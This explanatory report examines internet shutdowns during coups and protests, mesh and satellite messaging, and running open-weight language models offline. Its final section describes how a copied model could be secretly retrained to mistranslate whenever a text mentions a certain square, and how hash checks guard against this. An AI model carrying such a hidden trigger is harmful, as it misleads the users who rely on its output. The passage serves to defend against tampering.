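International Crisis Group's *Myanmar’s Military Struggles to Control the Virtual Battlefield* (2021) describes how the army tried one kind of shutdown after another. In the early hours of 1 February it detained members of the elected government and sent soldiers into the offices of mobile operators and internet providers to make them cut all phone and internet connections. The shutdown stopped news of the coup from spreading, but it also closed factories and shut down the entire banking system. By early afternoon the army had restored access.

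The next day medical workers used Facebook to launch a civil disobedience movement, refusing to work for the new regime. The army ordered Facebook blocked on 3 February, and Twitter and Instagram two days later. Demand for VPNs rose by 7,200 per cent on 4 February, and the blocks had little effect. As street protests grew on 6 February, the army cut the internet for more than 24 hours, then restored it in time for the working week.

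Starting on 15 February, the army cut internet access every night at 1 a.m. Police were making arrests at night, and people had been livestreaming the raids. In some cases so many neighbours came out that the police had to back off. Cutting access only at night stopped the livestreams while still letting banks operate during the day.

None of this stopped the movement, and millions marched on 22 February. On 15 March the army ordered all mobile data cut off. It shut down public wi-fi two days later and most wireless home connections from 2 April. By one estimate, active connections fell from nearly 25 million to about 600,000. Some of International Crisis Group's sources thought the army also wanted to keep news of the protests from its own soldiers, many of whom had been confined to their bases since January.

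In some regional cities, protests stopped almost immediately. On 24 March activists called a "silent strike", in which everyone would stay at home, but large crowds marched that day in several towns, apparently because nobody there had heard of the change of plan. People in those towns were still willing to protest but could no longer coordinate with the rest of the country.

### How much the mobile data cut reduced protest

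In *Technology of liberation or control*, the economist Alexander Fertig used the March cut as a natural experiment. He estimated from maps of signal strength how many people in each township had reliable mobile internet, then compared the change in protests between well-connected and poorly connected townships. The cut was national, so every township lost mobile data, but those where few people had a signal lost little. His data came from a database of protests and political violence, and from more than 17 million Facebook posts.

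When the cut began, daily Facebook posts fell by more than half and protests by about 25 per cent. Beyond this national decline, the cut reduced protests in a township by 8 to 9 per cent in the following weeks for every additional 10,000 connected people there. Fertig found no corresponding effect on violent events such as armed clashes and attacks on civilians.

The method assumes that protests in the two kinds of township would have changed in the same way without the cut. That is open to doubt, because soldiers had been using lethal force more often since late February and may have concentrated on cities, which are better connected. A cut also makes protests harder to report, so some may have gone unrecorded. But if poor reporting explained the whole decline, recorded violence should have fallen too, unless deaths are much more likely than marches to be reported.

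The estimate also counts protests without measuring how many people attended them. It concerns a cut that came six weeks after the coup, when people had already met in the streets and made arrangements that did not depend on Facebook. A similar cut on the first night might have hurt an unprepared opposition more.

Later shutdowns in Myanmar still reduced Facebook use, but they no longer had a significant effect on protest. By then the regime was arresting growing numbers of people for their posts, and its supporters were filling Facebook with propaganda and threats. Fertig thinks opponents had probably stopped discussing politics there, so losing access made little difference to them. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Technology of Liberation or Control* reports that, over the longer term, places with more internet access had more political violence and were more firmly under military control.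 People consolidating power may gain more from leaving a network on than from shutting it down once they can monitor it closely enough.

### Evidence that shutdowns backfire

Egypt is the classic case of a shutdown that failed. Early on 28 January 2011, after three days of unrest, President Hosni Mubarak's government shut down the internet and mobile networks. Hassanpour (2017), in *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest*, shows that protests in Cairo, which had centred on Tahrir Square, then broke out all over the city. By 6 p.m. they had overwhelmed the police, and the government called in the army. Mubarak fell two weeks later. In an earlier paper, quoted by Poynter (2011), Hassanpour gave three reasons why the protests spread: the shutdown affected people who had taken no interest in the unrest, it forced people to meet face to face, and it made the revolt less centralized. Gerbaudo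 (2013), in *The ‘Kill Switch’ as ‘Suicide Switch’*, also argues that the blackout helped to mobilize people.

Hassanpour's theory is a version of Granovetter's threshold model in which, as Slee (2011) explains, people respond to what their neighbours in a network are doing. Take someone who will protest once 10 per cent of the people they can see are protesting. With the internet on, this person sees the whole city, where 2 per cent are protesting, and stays at home. With it off, they see only the 50 people on their street. If six of those 50 are protesting, that is 12 per cent, so the person joins. But if 15 per cent of the city is protesting and nobody on their street is, the shutdown keeps them at home. A shutdown can therefore spread protest to new neighbourhoods early in an uprising and weaken it later, when news of large crowds would have brought more people out.

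Protest would probably have spread across Cairo on 28 January even with the internet on, so the Egyptian case is weaker evidence than it appears. That day was a Friday, and organizers had already called for marches after midday prayers, which people attend at mosques throughout the city.

Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo studied daily protest data from African countries that imposed shutdowns between January 2017 and May 2019. They found no strong, immediate effect on protests in either direction. Where protests had already been going on for some time, they generally continued as before or surged after a shutdown. In Ethiopia, one of the two days with the highest number of peaceful demonstrations fell in the middle of a social media shutdown. In Sudan, the government disrupted social media for 68 days from December 2018, but protests continued, partly because an association of 17 professional unions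 coordinated them. The army removed President Omar al-Bashir in April 2019.

Rydzak and colleagues do not claim that the shutdowns caused the surges. They chose cases where people were already protesting, and a government is most likely to cut the network when it expects protest to grow. A similar difficulty arises in India, where Miner (2025), in *Strategic disruptions*, finds that the pattern of shutdowns fits a strategy of targeting political opponents. Places that lose access therefore differ from places that keep it.

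Schiller (2024) gets round this problem in a preliminary paper, *Disconnecting Dissent*. When Indian authorities order a shutdown in one district, some of its subdistricts still receive a signal from long-range phone towers across the district border. Schiller compared 102 such subdistricts with 128 neighbouring ones that lost access under the same orders, in the week before and the week after each shutdown began.

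In the week after a shutdown, the average subdistrict that still received a signal had about 0.46 fewer riots, while the average one without a signal had only about 0.21 fewer. Riots fell in both groups because officials tend to act when unrest is at its height. Shutdowns appear to have slowed the return to calm, though an official who saw only the second figure might conclude that they had worked. Schiller found no detectable change in peaceful protests. The result for riots is only marginally significant under his most cautious statistical test, and the study leaves out Jammu and Kashmir, where shutdowns are longest and most frequent.

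The Indian and Burmese results differ, but they could have the same cause. A large peaceful march needs somebody to announce a time and place and to keep order, but a riot doesn't. If a shutdown removes organization but leaves people just as angry, it could reduce marches in one country and increase riots in another. Both effects would hurt the opponents of a coup, because they need visible crowds and because soldiers who are reluctant to fire on peaceful people may be less reluctant to fire on rioters.

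A shutdown may not turn the public against those who ordered it. The political scientist Rebecca Strauch used records of internet outages and the Afrobarometer, a survey of public opinion across Africa, to compare people interviewed before and after an outage. She expected them to hold the government accountable for it, but found that they did not. One possible reason is that people can't always tell a deliberate cut from a fault. According to Rosson and Anthonio, authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of the shutdowns they imposed during protests and political instability in 2025. Soldiers who have just announced a coup would find it harder to pass off a blackout as a fault.

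### Nepal, September 2025

On 4 September 2025 Nepal's government publicly banned 26 social media platforms that had not complied with new registration rules, and the ban itself became a reason to protest. The protests soon turned into a wider revolt against corruption and the government's handling of the economy. Security forces used lethal force, and more than 75 people died in the unrest. The government lifted the ban on 8 September, and the prime minister resigned shortly afterwards.

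Protesters then used Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, to debate who should lead an interim government. In an online poll, they favoured Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, who took office as interim prime minister on 12 September. The poll had no legal force, and anyone who could join the server could take part. But it helped a movement without recognized leaders put forward a candidate within days.

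The uprising in Nepal was a revolt against a sitting government, not resistance to a coup, and the government had not prepared for a fight. It blocked social media platforms but left the internet on, which angered daily users without preventing them from organizing. A full blackout would have angered people at least as much but made it much harder for them to act.

### When a cut suppresses, disperses or provokes protest

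These cases suggest that a shutdown is most likely to suppress protest when organizers depend on a single platform and have few members who know one another, as in Myanmar's regional cities. It is more likely to spread protest to more places when people have already decided to go out and live close together, as in Cairo. It is most likely to provoke protest when it is obviously deliberate, affects people who weren't already involved, and leaves them other ways to communicate, as in Nepal.

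Dispersal can help or harm the opponents, depending on what they need to do. Cairo's police could have surrounded one square more easily than they could have controlled a whole city. But in Seoul, demonstrations scattered across the suburbs would have done little to protect the vote.

### What a shutdown costs the people who order it

A new regime has to pay its soldiers and officials, and it needs businesses to keep working if it wants life to seem back to normal. An internet shutdown can disrupt both. Germany's putschists had trouble in 1920 because the banks refused them money, while Myanmar's generals closed the banks themselves by cutting the network. Schneier reports that Afghanistan's two-day blackout in September 2025 interrupted banking and grounded flights. In Myanmar, the Norwegian company Telenor wrote off its entire business there, worth about $780 million.

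An internet shutdown also deprives consolidators of information. Myanmar's police had a team that followed opponents on social media, but such a team gets no new posts from people who are offline. AI does not solve this problem, because software for finding organizers needs recent messages and locations too. A regime that uses commercial AI models over the internet must also keep some connections open for itself.

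From mid-April 2021, Myanmar's army tried to reduce these costs by whitelisting, which means blocking everything except approved services. Mobile operators began to let through banking apps and later Microsoft's office software. International Crisis Group expected users to find ways to reach the wider internet through the approved services, and small businesses to suffer. When both sides use AI, whitelisting could be the most dangerous kind of shutdown, because the consolidators could approve the AI services that their own ministries use and cut off everyone else's.

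### How the timing of a cut changes the race

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that consolidators need 48 hours without AI and 24 with it, while opponents need 72 hours without it and 18 with it. With the network on, the opponents win. Suppose also that the only effect of a shutdown is to take away AI, and that a side without it does its remaining work at its old speed. If the shutdown comes after *t* hours, the opponents finish at 72 − 3*t* hours. The consolidators finish at 48 − *t* hours if they lose AI too, and at 24 hours if they keep it.

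If both sides lose AI, an internet shutdown wins the contest for the consolidators only if it comes before hour 12. If whitelisting lets the consolidators keep AI, they have until hour 16. A real shutdown would probably hurt the opponents more than assumed here, because it would also take away the ordinary phones and messaging apps they had before AI.

The cost of a shutdown grows with its length, so shutting down the internet is a more attractive option when the struggle will be short. Myanmar's first blackout was too expensive to keep up for a full working day. In Seoul, Yoon's address began late on a weekday evening, when banks were closed, and the Assembly voted to lift martial law less than three hours later. A full blackout at the start of the address would have stopped the Democratic Party's messages to its lawmakers and Lee's livestream. A blackout at midnight would have been too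 late to prevent a quorum. Even the earlier blackout might have failed, because Yoon spoke on television and lawmakers already knew they had to get to the Assembly.

Opponents can prepare by giving people similar knowledge in advance. A union might tell its members that if phones and the internet stay down for two hours after reports of a coup, everyone should go to their local branch at noon. The blackout then serves as the signal to meet, because everyone in the city notices it at about the same time and each member knows that the others have the same instructions.

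Such a plan needs no AI and no network, but police may learn of it beforehand and wait at the branches. It is also hard to change, as the marches on the day of Myanmar's silent strike showed. Organizers who want to move or cancel a meeting still need a way to send messages, such as a satellite link or an app that passes messages from phone to phone.

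## Sending messages when the network is watched or cut

After a takeover, organizers can use two kinds of messaging app. Apps with end-to-end encryption let only the sender and recipients read a message, so police cannot get its contents from the phone company or the app's servers. However, these apps need a working network. Mesh apps work without one because phones pass messages to each other by short-range radio, usually Bluetooth. They are slower and cover less ground, and the best-known ones have had serious security flaws.

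While the network is up, an encrypted app is usually a better choice than phone calls or ordinary texts. Signal and WhatsApp encrypt every chat end to end. But *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* (2026), a study of the surveillance of Ugandans protesting an oil pipeline, notes that secure messaging assumes fairly cheap and reliable internet access. During a five-week internet shutdown in Sudan's revolution, activists went back to calls and texts, which phone companies can intercept.

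### How a message crosses a crowd

Phones running a mesh app send out short radio signals and listen for others nearby. When two phones with the app Bridgefy first come into range, they exchange encryption keys. *Breaking Bridgefy, again*, by Albrecht, Eikenberg and Paterson, analysed a version in which people could send private messages only to someone whose phone had already been in range of theirs, so an organizer could not write privately to a stranger across town.

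A phone can send a message beyond its own radio range by passing it to nearby phones, which relay it to others near them. Each message carries a counter that every relaying phone lowers by one, and the message goes no further when the counter reaches zero. Without this limit, messages would circulate forever. A message limited to ten hops of 30 metres each can travel at most 300 metres.

In many systems, a phone also stores messages when no other phone is in range and passes them on when one appears, so people can carry messages across gaps in the network without knowing it.

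Physically carrying messages matters because long chains of phones are unlikely to form. Sending a message 5 kilometres in 30-metre hops takes about 167 phones, all running the app and each within range of the next. A cyclist carrying the message at 15 kilometres an hour would cover the same distance in 20 minutes.

Phones are usually spread over an area rather than along a line, so how far a message can travel depends on how many other phones each one can reach. If 10,000 people fill a square 100 metres wide and 1 per cent of them are running a mesh messaging app, each of those 100 phones has, on average, up to 28 others in range. In a city with 16,000 people per square kilometre, about as dense as Seoul, the same 1 per cent gives each phone an average of only 0.45 others in range. Randomly scattered phones link up over long distances only when each can reach about 4.5 others, so roughly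 one resident in ten would have to run the app, and more where walls block the signal. Mesh messaging therefore suits a packed square, and people can carry messages from one square to the next.

In a packed square, phones interfere with one another's signals. In *Amigo* (2025), Inyangson and colleagues simulated crowds that moved as Hong Kong's protesters had. When every phone passed on every message, the network became congested. Amigo instead groups phones by location and has one phone in each group pass messages on. This delivered about as many messages with far fewer transmissions, but still performed poorly with some patterns of movement. Schmidheiser and Radenkovic (2026), in *Distributed Intelligent Ad Hoc Routing Agents for Communication at Protests*, added rules that favour well-connected phones and avoid overloaded ones. Their version delivered as many messages or slightly more,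 through fewer phones. They also describe Anix, a system for large areas that may need close to a day to get a message to 90 per cent of its network.

### Hong Kong, 2019

In 2019 hundreds of thousands of people in Hong Kong protested against a bill to allow extradition to mainland China. Downloads of the mesh messaging app Bridgefy rose by almost 4,000 per cent in two months, according to The Week's *Bridgefy*. The protests became the standard example of mesh messaging, although there is little evidence that protesters relied on it.

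The best evidence comes from *Collective Information Security in Large-Scale Urban Protests* (Albrecht, Jensen and colleagues, 2021), which draws on interviews with 11 people with experience of the Hong Kong protests. Most had heard of Bridgefy, but none had used it successfully. "It just doesn't work," one said. Such apps seemed more popular to interviewees who had stayed away from the front line than to those who had been there. A reporter who tried Bridgefy in the streets for the South China Morning Post's *We tested a messaging app used by Hong Kong protesters* waited 30 minutes for a first reply and got five in all, while groups on the messaging app Telegram were full of news.

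Something similar had happened in 2014, when Hong Kong protesters downloaded a mesh app called FireChat because of rumours that the government would cut the internet. Li, who downloaded the app, recalls that the government never did.

Eleven interviews are too few to rule out that other protesters used mesh apps. The researchers approached more than 60 people, and many declined for their own safety. But downloads show only that people wanted the app, and the internet stayed on again in 2019, so most people had no need to open Bridgefy.

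All 11 interviewees used Telegram. Protesters used its public groups, some with 50,000 members, to share news and vote on where to go next. These polls often drew several thousand votes. On LIHKG, a forum open only to people with a Hong Kong email address, protesters debated and voted on broader strategy until police monitoring made it unsuitable for planning. Another study, which did not interview protesters, reports that they also used AirDrop, Apple's feature for sending files to nearby devices. AirDrop doesn't relay files, so each recipient has to pass them on by hand.

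Protesters chose Telegram partly because they thought it was more secure than it was. One interviewee believed that group chats could have end-to-end encryption, but Telegram offers it only for chats between two people. The groups were protected because Hong Kong's authorities could not reach the company's servers. Interviewees rejected Signal, which does encrypt groups, because at the time it revealed their phone numbers and did not let them delete other people's copies of a message.

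At the largest marches, phones stopped working because too many people were using the network. Protesters fell back on texts and hand signals. Moving two fingers like scissors, for example, meant the front line needed scissors.

### What researchers found in Bridgefy, and what the company fixed

Albrecht, Blasco and colleagues (*Mesh Messaging in Large-scale Protests*, 2021) showed that an attacker could track users of the messaging app Bridgefy, read their messages, impersonate anyone, and shut down the whole network with one specially made message. The developers learned of these flaws in 2020 and responded by adopting Signal's encryption method, which experts regard highly. They then resumed promoting the app for dangerous situations.

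Good encryption didn't help Bridgefy much because the app used it badly. Albrecht, Eikenberg and Paterson found that an attacker could connect to a sender's phone, briefly pose as the intended recipient, and switch back to their own identity after the phone had queued a message but before it encrypted it. The phone then encrypted the message with the attacker's key. In a test of 100 messages, the attacker read 56. Attackers could still track users and forge public messages, though a malicious message now disabled only the phones that received it directly from the attacker.

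In August 2021, the developers fixed the flaw that exposed private messages, three months after hearing about it. They declined to announce it, saying that this might endanger users. According to *Breaking Bridgefy, again*, it was still unclear in early 2022 whether they had fixed another flaw, which could expose public messages in other companies' apps built with Bridgefy's software but did not affect the Bridgefy app. A security review that Bridgefy requested from 7ASecurity (2023) found no problems in its offline messaging or its use of Signal's method, but found several significant vulnerabilities elsewhere. The review came more than two years after the first warning. In the meantime, people in Myanmar had downloaded the app after the 2021 coup.

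### Bitchat and its imitators

Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, released a mesh app called Bitchat in July 2025. That month, Trail of Bits' *Building secure messaging is hard* (2025) advised against using it for anything sensitive, but credited Dorsey for publishing the code and warning users that nobody had reviewed its security. A later audit by BARGHEST found that attackers could insert unauthenticated messages into the network.

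Protesters were soon using it anyway. *Distributed Accountability in Democracy* (2025) cites reports of its use in Nepal's protests that September. In January 2026 many Ugandans downloaded it before an election during which the government cut the internet. A Ugandan task force reportedly blocked it by blocking Bluetooth. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) notes that nobody has published technical details or confirmed the claim. Blocking Bluetooth across a country would take transmitters almost everywhere, though police could probably jam a single square.

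In Iran the most popular mesh app was Noghteha, a Persian version of Bitchat whose code is secret. It was downloaded more than 72,000 times between 8 and 10 January 2026. Iran's near-total blackout began on the evening of the 8th, so many of these downloads probably came just before it or from people abroad. Aceto and colleagues note that the usual tools for monitoring the internet cannot detect mesh traffic, so nobody knows how many messages arrived. 7ASecurity (2026) audited Noghteha that month, but people who needed it on the 8th had to use it before the results were available.

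Protesters in India reportedly used mesh apps as well as downloading them. *Amid youth protests, Centre directs blocking of messaging app* (Scroll.in, 2026) reports that student protesters in central Delhi communicated through Bitchat when the authorities restricted internet access there in July 2026. *CJP Protests* (Ullekh NP, 2026) reports that they also used Bridgefy and Meshtastic, which works with small separate radios. Mesh messaging should work best in a crowd at one site, but these reports do not measure how quickly messages arrived or how many got lost.

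The Indian government ordered the software site GitHub to remove Bitchat's code, arguing that terrorists and criminals could use the app to evade lawful restrictions, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Protesters Use Bitchat to Bypass Internet Shutdown; Govt Seeks Takedown* (2026). GitHub complied, but copies remained elsewhere. By October the app had also disappeared from Apple's and Google's Indian app stores (Downes, *bitchat*, 2026). The app store removals probably matter more, because few people install apps any other way. A ban does not remove an app from phones that already have it, so opponents of a takeover gain a good deal by installing one early.

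### Satellite links

A satellite terminal connects directly to the internet abroad, which no mesh app can do alone. Iran bans private terminals, but activists have helped smuggle in about 50,000 for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite service, since the 2022 protests. That is roughly one for every 1,800 people. SpaceX reportedly made access free in Iran during the January 2026 blackout.

The government jammed the signals, and at times some areas lost up to 80 per cent of data packets, while others had little or no trouble. If each packet has a 20 per cent chance of getting through, it needs five attempts on average, so a short text may still arrive when a video call would fail. One working terminal could bring in a statement from a leader abroad, which mesh apps and messengers on foot could then spread.

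Satellite terminals are expensive, and police can spot the dishes. Newer satellites can connect to ordinary phones, but Aceto and colleagues found no reports of anyone in Iran using this. They also warn against depending on one private company, citing its conduct in Ukraine.

### What AI changes

Almost none of the gain from these tools comes from AI. Encryption, Bluetooth relays and satellite dishes work the same way without a language model, and even the "intelligent agents" that Schmidheiser and Radenkovic describe are rules for choosing which phone gets a message next.

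AI can make such tools quicker to build. IBTimes UK's *Jack Dorsey Drops Bitchat on App Store* (2025) calls Bitchat "vibe-coded", meaning AI wrote much of the code from plain-language instructions. But the same article reports that security researcher Alex Radocea found it easy to impersonate other users, which made the app unsafe.

Checking a messaging app for security flaws takes longer than most coups last. 7ASecurity spent 56 working days on Bridgefy and 12 on Noghteha, and Radically Open Security (2024) tested a similar app, Briar, for almost six weeks. AI can shorten this work considerably, but people consolidating power can use the same models to look for flaws to exploit.

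A shutdown gives the attackers an advantage. If both sides find the same flaw in a messaging app on the first day, the attackers can use it at once. The developers may write a fix within an hour, but they cannot send it to phones that are offline. People can pass a new version from one Android phone to another, though this is slow and gives the police a chance to hand out a fake one. Attackers do have to get within radio range, which is easy for a plain-clothes officer in a crowd. Opponents of the seizure therefore benefit most from AI audits that finish before a crisis.

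Slow delivery also makes AI's help with other tasks matter less. In the earlier example of a multilingual alert, AI cut the total time from 100 minutes to 70, with both totals including 15 minutes for half the members to see it. If messages had to travel by mesh network and bicycle, and those 15 minutes became six hours, the alert would take 445 minutes without AI and 415 with it. It would be only 1.07 times as fast with AI, even if the model still worked.

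The authorities can also allow AI but block the apps people would use to send what it writes. When Iran partly restored the internet in late January 2026, it allowed some services, including ChatGPT, but blocked WhatsApp. An organizer could have used ChatGPT to draft an appeal in seconds but been unable to send it to a WhatsApp group.

### Signs that a channel has failed

Encryption does not hide a group's messages from a police officer who has joined it. Hong Kong's protesters assumed that police were reading the large Telegram groups and relied on moving faster than the police could respond. If police are already waiting at a place that only one group has discussed, that is a clear sign that the group has been infiltrated. Some officers posed as volunteer drivers in a scheme that gave protesters lifts, even though its administrators checked drivers' licences.

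Small groups were safer because they admitted only people whom members had met at protests, sometimes after weeks or months. Opponents of a coup cannot vet people this way in one night, so they need groups that already exist.

A seized phone can expose everyone in its owner's chats. Protesters watched for arrests by sharing their locations, or by texting friends every hour and assuming an arrest after two or three hours of silence. Some scheduled a message before going out and cancelled it when they got home, so if it arrived, the sender was probably under arrest. The group's administrator would then remove that person and delete the group's messages from their phone. The deletion works only if the phone is still online, so police can prevent it by disconnecting the phone.

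During a shutdown, silence no longer indicates an arrest, because everyone is silent. Members can instead agree to meet at fixed times and treat a missed meeting as the warning.

A mesh network can fail without anyone noticing, because a message that reached nobody may look the same to the sender as one that reached the whole crowd. Organizers can test the network by asking someone on the far side of the crowd to reply. If the app crashes on several neighbouring phones at once, somebody may be attacking it. Messages can also arrive late and out of order, as they did in the reporter's test in Hong Kong, so a message like "go to the north gate now" should include the time it was sent and the name of someone nearby who can confirm it.

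## Running language models without an internet connection

Phones can pass messages directly to each other without an internet connection, but ChatGPT and similar services need one because their models run on a company's servers. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it on their own machine. Organizers who have done this can still draft, translate and sort reports when the internet is off. The chatbots that activists built in Belarus and Kenya ran on ChatGPT, so a shutdown would have stopped them.

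### How a state can take a hosted model away

A hosted model is also risky when the network is up, because the provider may store what organizers type and a government may demand those records. Anthropic, an American AI company, said in June 2026 that it kept customers' data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days.

A government can also order the provider to withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight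 Models*, 2026). Kahn (2026) reported that it did so late the same day, so the order took effect in less than seven hours. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Fable 5 came back online on 1 July, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to restore the restrictions. They were probably based on a 2018 law that lets the department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department often sends such letters about chips, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The government has since adopted an unpublished framework for new models, and Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s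 New De Facto AI...* that it is unclear which models the framework covers.

The method used in the June order, which was not part of a seizure of power, would suit a self-coup in a country with its own AI companies, because the leader already controls the department that writes the letters. Generals staging a coup in another country have no such authority over an American provider and would have to block its service at their border.

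Weights that people have already downloaded are much harder to withdraw. Khawam notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the US government only a narrow path to regulating such models. A government can still pressure download sites, as India's did over Bitchat's code, so opponents need to download their copies before that happens.

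### How large a model fits

A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training, and they take up most of the memory it needs:

memory in gigabytes (GB) = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually publish parameters at 16 bits each. Quantization rounds them to fewer bits, which saves memory but somewhat reduces quality. A model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 GB at 16 bits and 4 GB at 4 bits.

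Files are often somewhat larger than the formula predicts. In *Qwen3.6-27B*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) lists a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba at 55.6 GB in full and 16.8 GB in a "4-bit" version. The formula predicts 54 GB and 13.5 GB. The 4-bit file is about a quarter larger than predicted because such versions keep some parameters at higher precision.

A model's speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the device running it can read its memory. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the device has to read all of an ordinary model's weights to produce each one. If the weights take up 4 GB and the device reads 60 GB a second, it can produce at most 60 ÷ 4 = 15 tokens a second.

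That is fast enough for an alert. A 200-word English text is about 270 tokens, so four translations of similar length would take about 72 seconds. A hosted model producing 74 tokens a second, the rate Willison cites for one of OpenAI's, would take about 15 seconds. The slower model would therefore add about a minute to an alert that, in the earlier example, took at least 40 minutes even with AI and a list of speakers.

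Google's Gemma 4 family, released in 2026, has versions for most devices. The memory figures and scores (out of 100) in this table come from the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). The speeds are upper limits calculated from the bandwidth above. The device sizes for the two largest models are estimates that leave room for other software.

| Model | Quantized weights | Suitable device | Tokens a second at 60 GB/s | Reading infographics | Finding passages in a very long text |
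|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 0.8 GB | Phone with 6 GB | 75 | 63.9 | 19.1 |
| E4B | 2.3 GB | Phone with 8 GB | 26 | 70.0 | 25.4 |
| 12B | 7.65 GB | Laptop with 16 GB | 8 | 88.4 | 43.4 |
| 26B-A4B | 16.2 GB | Laptop with 24 GB | 21 | 89.3 | 44.1 |
| 31B | 19.2 GB | Laptop with 32 GB | 3 | 92.0 | 66.4 |

The 26B-A4B model is faster than its size suggests because it uses only about 2.8 GB of its weights for each token. The figures for the two phone models cover text only. The Decoder gives about 1.3 GB and 2.5 GB for the versions in Google's phone app. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop* that Google designed the 12B model for laptops with at least 16 GB of memory.

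Many laptops read memory faster than 60 GB a second. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (2026), Willison reports getting 15 to 30 tokens a second from a 17 GB Alibaba model on a high-end laptop with 128 GB of memory and on a small desktop machine. Few volunteers own anything comparable, but a party needs only one or two such machines in each city.

### How good the small models are

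Google tested the phone models on translating recorded speech into English, scoring them by overlap with a human translation. Across seven languages, E4B averaged 38.2 and E2B 35.4. E4B scored 49.4 on Russian but only 21.9 on Chinese. This skill would help a party brief foreign journalists, but appealing to a minority requires translating from the national language into a smaller one. The score is also a poor measure of the most dangerous mistakes, since leaving out one "not" barely changes the overlap.

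These models are particularly weak in smaller languages. Gemma 4 E2B breaks words in Assamese, a language of north-eastern India, into very many fragments, or tokens, according to *AssameseLM-E2B* (2026). This also slows the model down. If a language needs three times as many tokens as English, the 200-word alert takes 54 seconds instead of 18 at 15 tokens a second. Because the weights are open, researchers can remedy this by training the model further on the language, as *AssameseLM-E2B* did, but they have to finish that work before a crisis.

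Summarizing hundreds of incoming reports requires finding the right details in a long text, which the small models do badly. The last column of the table comes from a test in which the model has to pick the right passage from several similar ones in a very long conversation. A model running on a phone should therefore work on small batches, such as 20 messages from one district, and someone should check the summary against the originals.

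The laptop models are good at reading images, so they could turn a photographed decree into text for translation. Willison asked the Alibaba model to draw boxes around the pelicans in a photograph, and it placed the boxes almost exactly. One photograph is not much of a test, but a model with this skill could help volunteers find vehicles in street photographs.

Google measured these scores with the models in "thinking" mode, in which they write out their reasoning before they answer, and this takes a long time on a slow device. On its default setting, Willison's model took 21 minutes to draw a pelican on a bicycle. With reasoning off, it took just over two minutes but drew a worse bicycle. Organizers in a hurry would have to accept somewhat lower quality than the table suggests.

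### How far open-weight models trail the strongest ones

Epoch AI, a research group, combined the results of many tests and found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. This counts an open model as having caught up if the closed one is not significantly better. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher, the gap is six months. Epoch AI warns that both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not always release their strongest models.

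Later estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for cyber, down from six to ten through most of 2025. A US government centre put one leading Chinese model eight months behind the frontier, according to FutureSearch.

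These figures describe the largest open models, which do not fit on a laptop. One of the best, GLM 5.1, has 744 billion parameters and would need 372 GB of memory even at 4 bits per parameter. For models that fit on a single gaming graphics card, Epoch AI estimated a gap of 6 to 12 months in August 2025, and said the gap in real use might be somewhat longer. Models small enough to run on a phone are further behind.

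A lag of a year matters little for drafting an appeal or translating it into French. On the site Arena, people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. In June 2026, Gemma 4 31B, which runs on a laptop, had a rating of 1451 there, and the top model, Fable 5, had 1508. Ignoring ties, that difference means people would prefer Gemma's answer to Fable's about 42 per cent of the time. The lag matters more for finding security flaws in a messaging app, where the side with the newest model may find a flaw months before the other side can.

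### What a local model changes in a shutdown

In the earlier example of a shutdown, AI made the opponents four times as fast, and consolidators who kept their own AI could win by cutting the network before hour 16. If the opponents have local models that keep them three times as fast as they would be without AI, and the network is cut after *t* hours, they finish at hour 24 − *t*/3. The consolidators need 24 hours, so they can at best tie, by cutting the network at the start. If the local models only double the opponents' speed, the opponents finish at hour 36 − *t*, and the consolidators can still win by cutting the network before hour 12.

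These figures again leave out the loss of phones and messaging apps. A translated appeal stays on the laptop until somebody delivers it by hand or sends it over a mesh network, and a local model doesn't shorten that delay.

A local model also lacks current news. Gemma 4's training data ends in January 2025, so without a connection it has no information about the South Korean Constitutional Court's removal of Yoon from office that April, or about an announcement a general made an hour ago. Volunteers have to type in or photograph any newer information. The model can't check whether that information is true, so it may produce a clear and accurate summary of a forged decree.

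### Preparing, and what goes wrong

Organizers have to download a model before the internet is cut off. On a connection of 20 megabits a second, a 17 GB model takes almost two hours and a 2.5 GB phone model about 17 minutes. They also need the program that runs the model, and should try it in flight mode on the tasks they expect to give it. One person with a copy can pass it on to others, and copying the 17 GB file to a memory stick that writes 100 megabytes a second takes about three minutes.

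A model copied from a stranger may have been tampered with. Somebody could retrain it to translate normally except when a text mentions a certain public square, and testing a few sentences would probably not reveal this. Checking the file's hash is safer. This is a short code calculated from the whole file, and it changes if anyone alters a single bit. Organizers can write down the publisher's hash in advance and compare it with their copy's hash later, even offline. A digital signature also shows who published the file. Neither check shows that the publisher is honest, which matters because many people use compressed versions made by someone other than the original developer. The program that runs the model needs the same checks, because a tampered one could copy files or send out the user's location.

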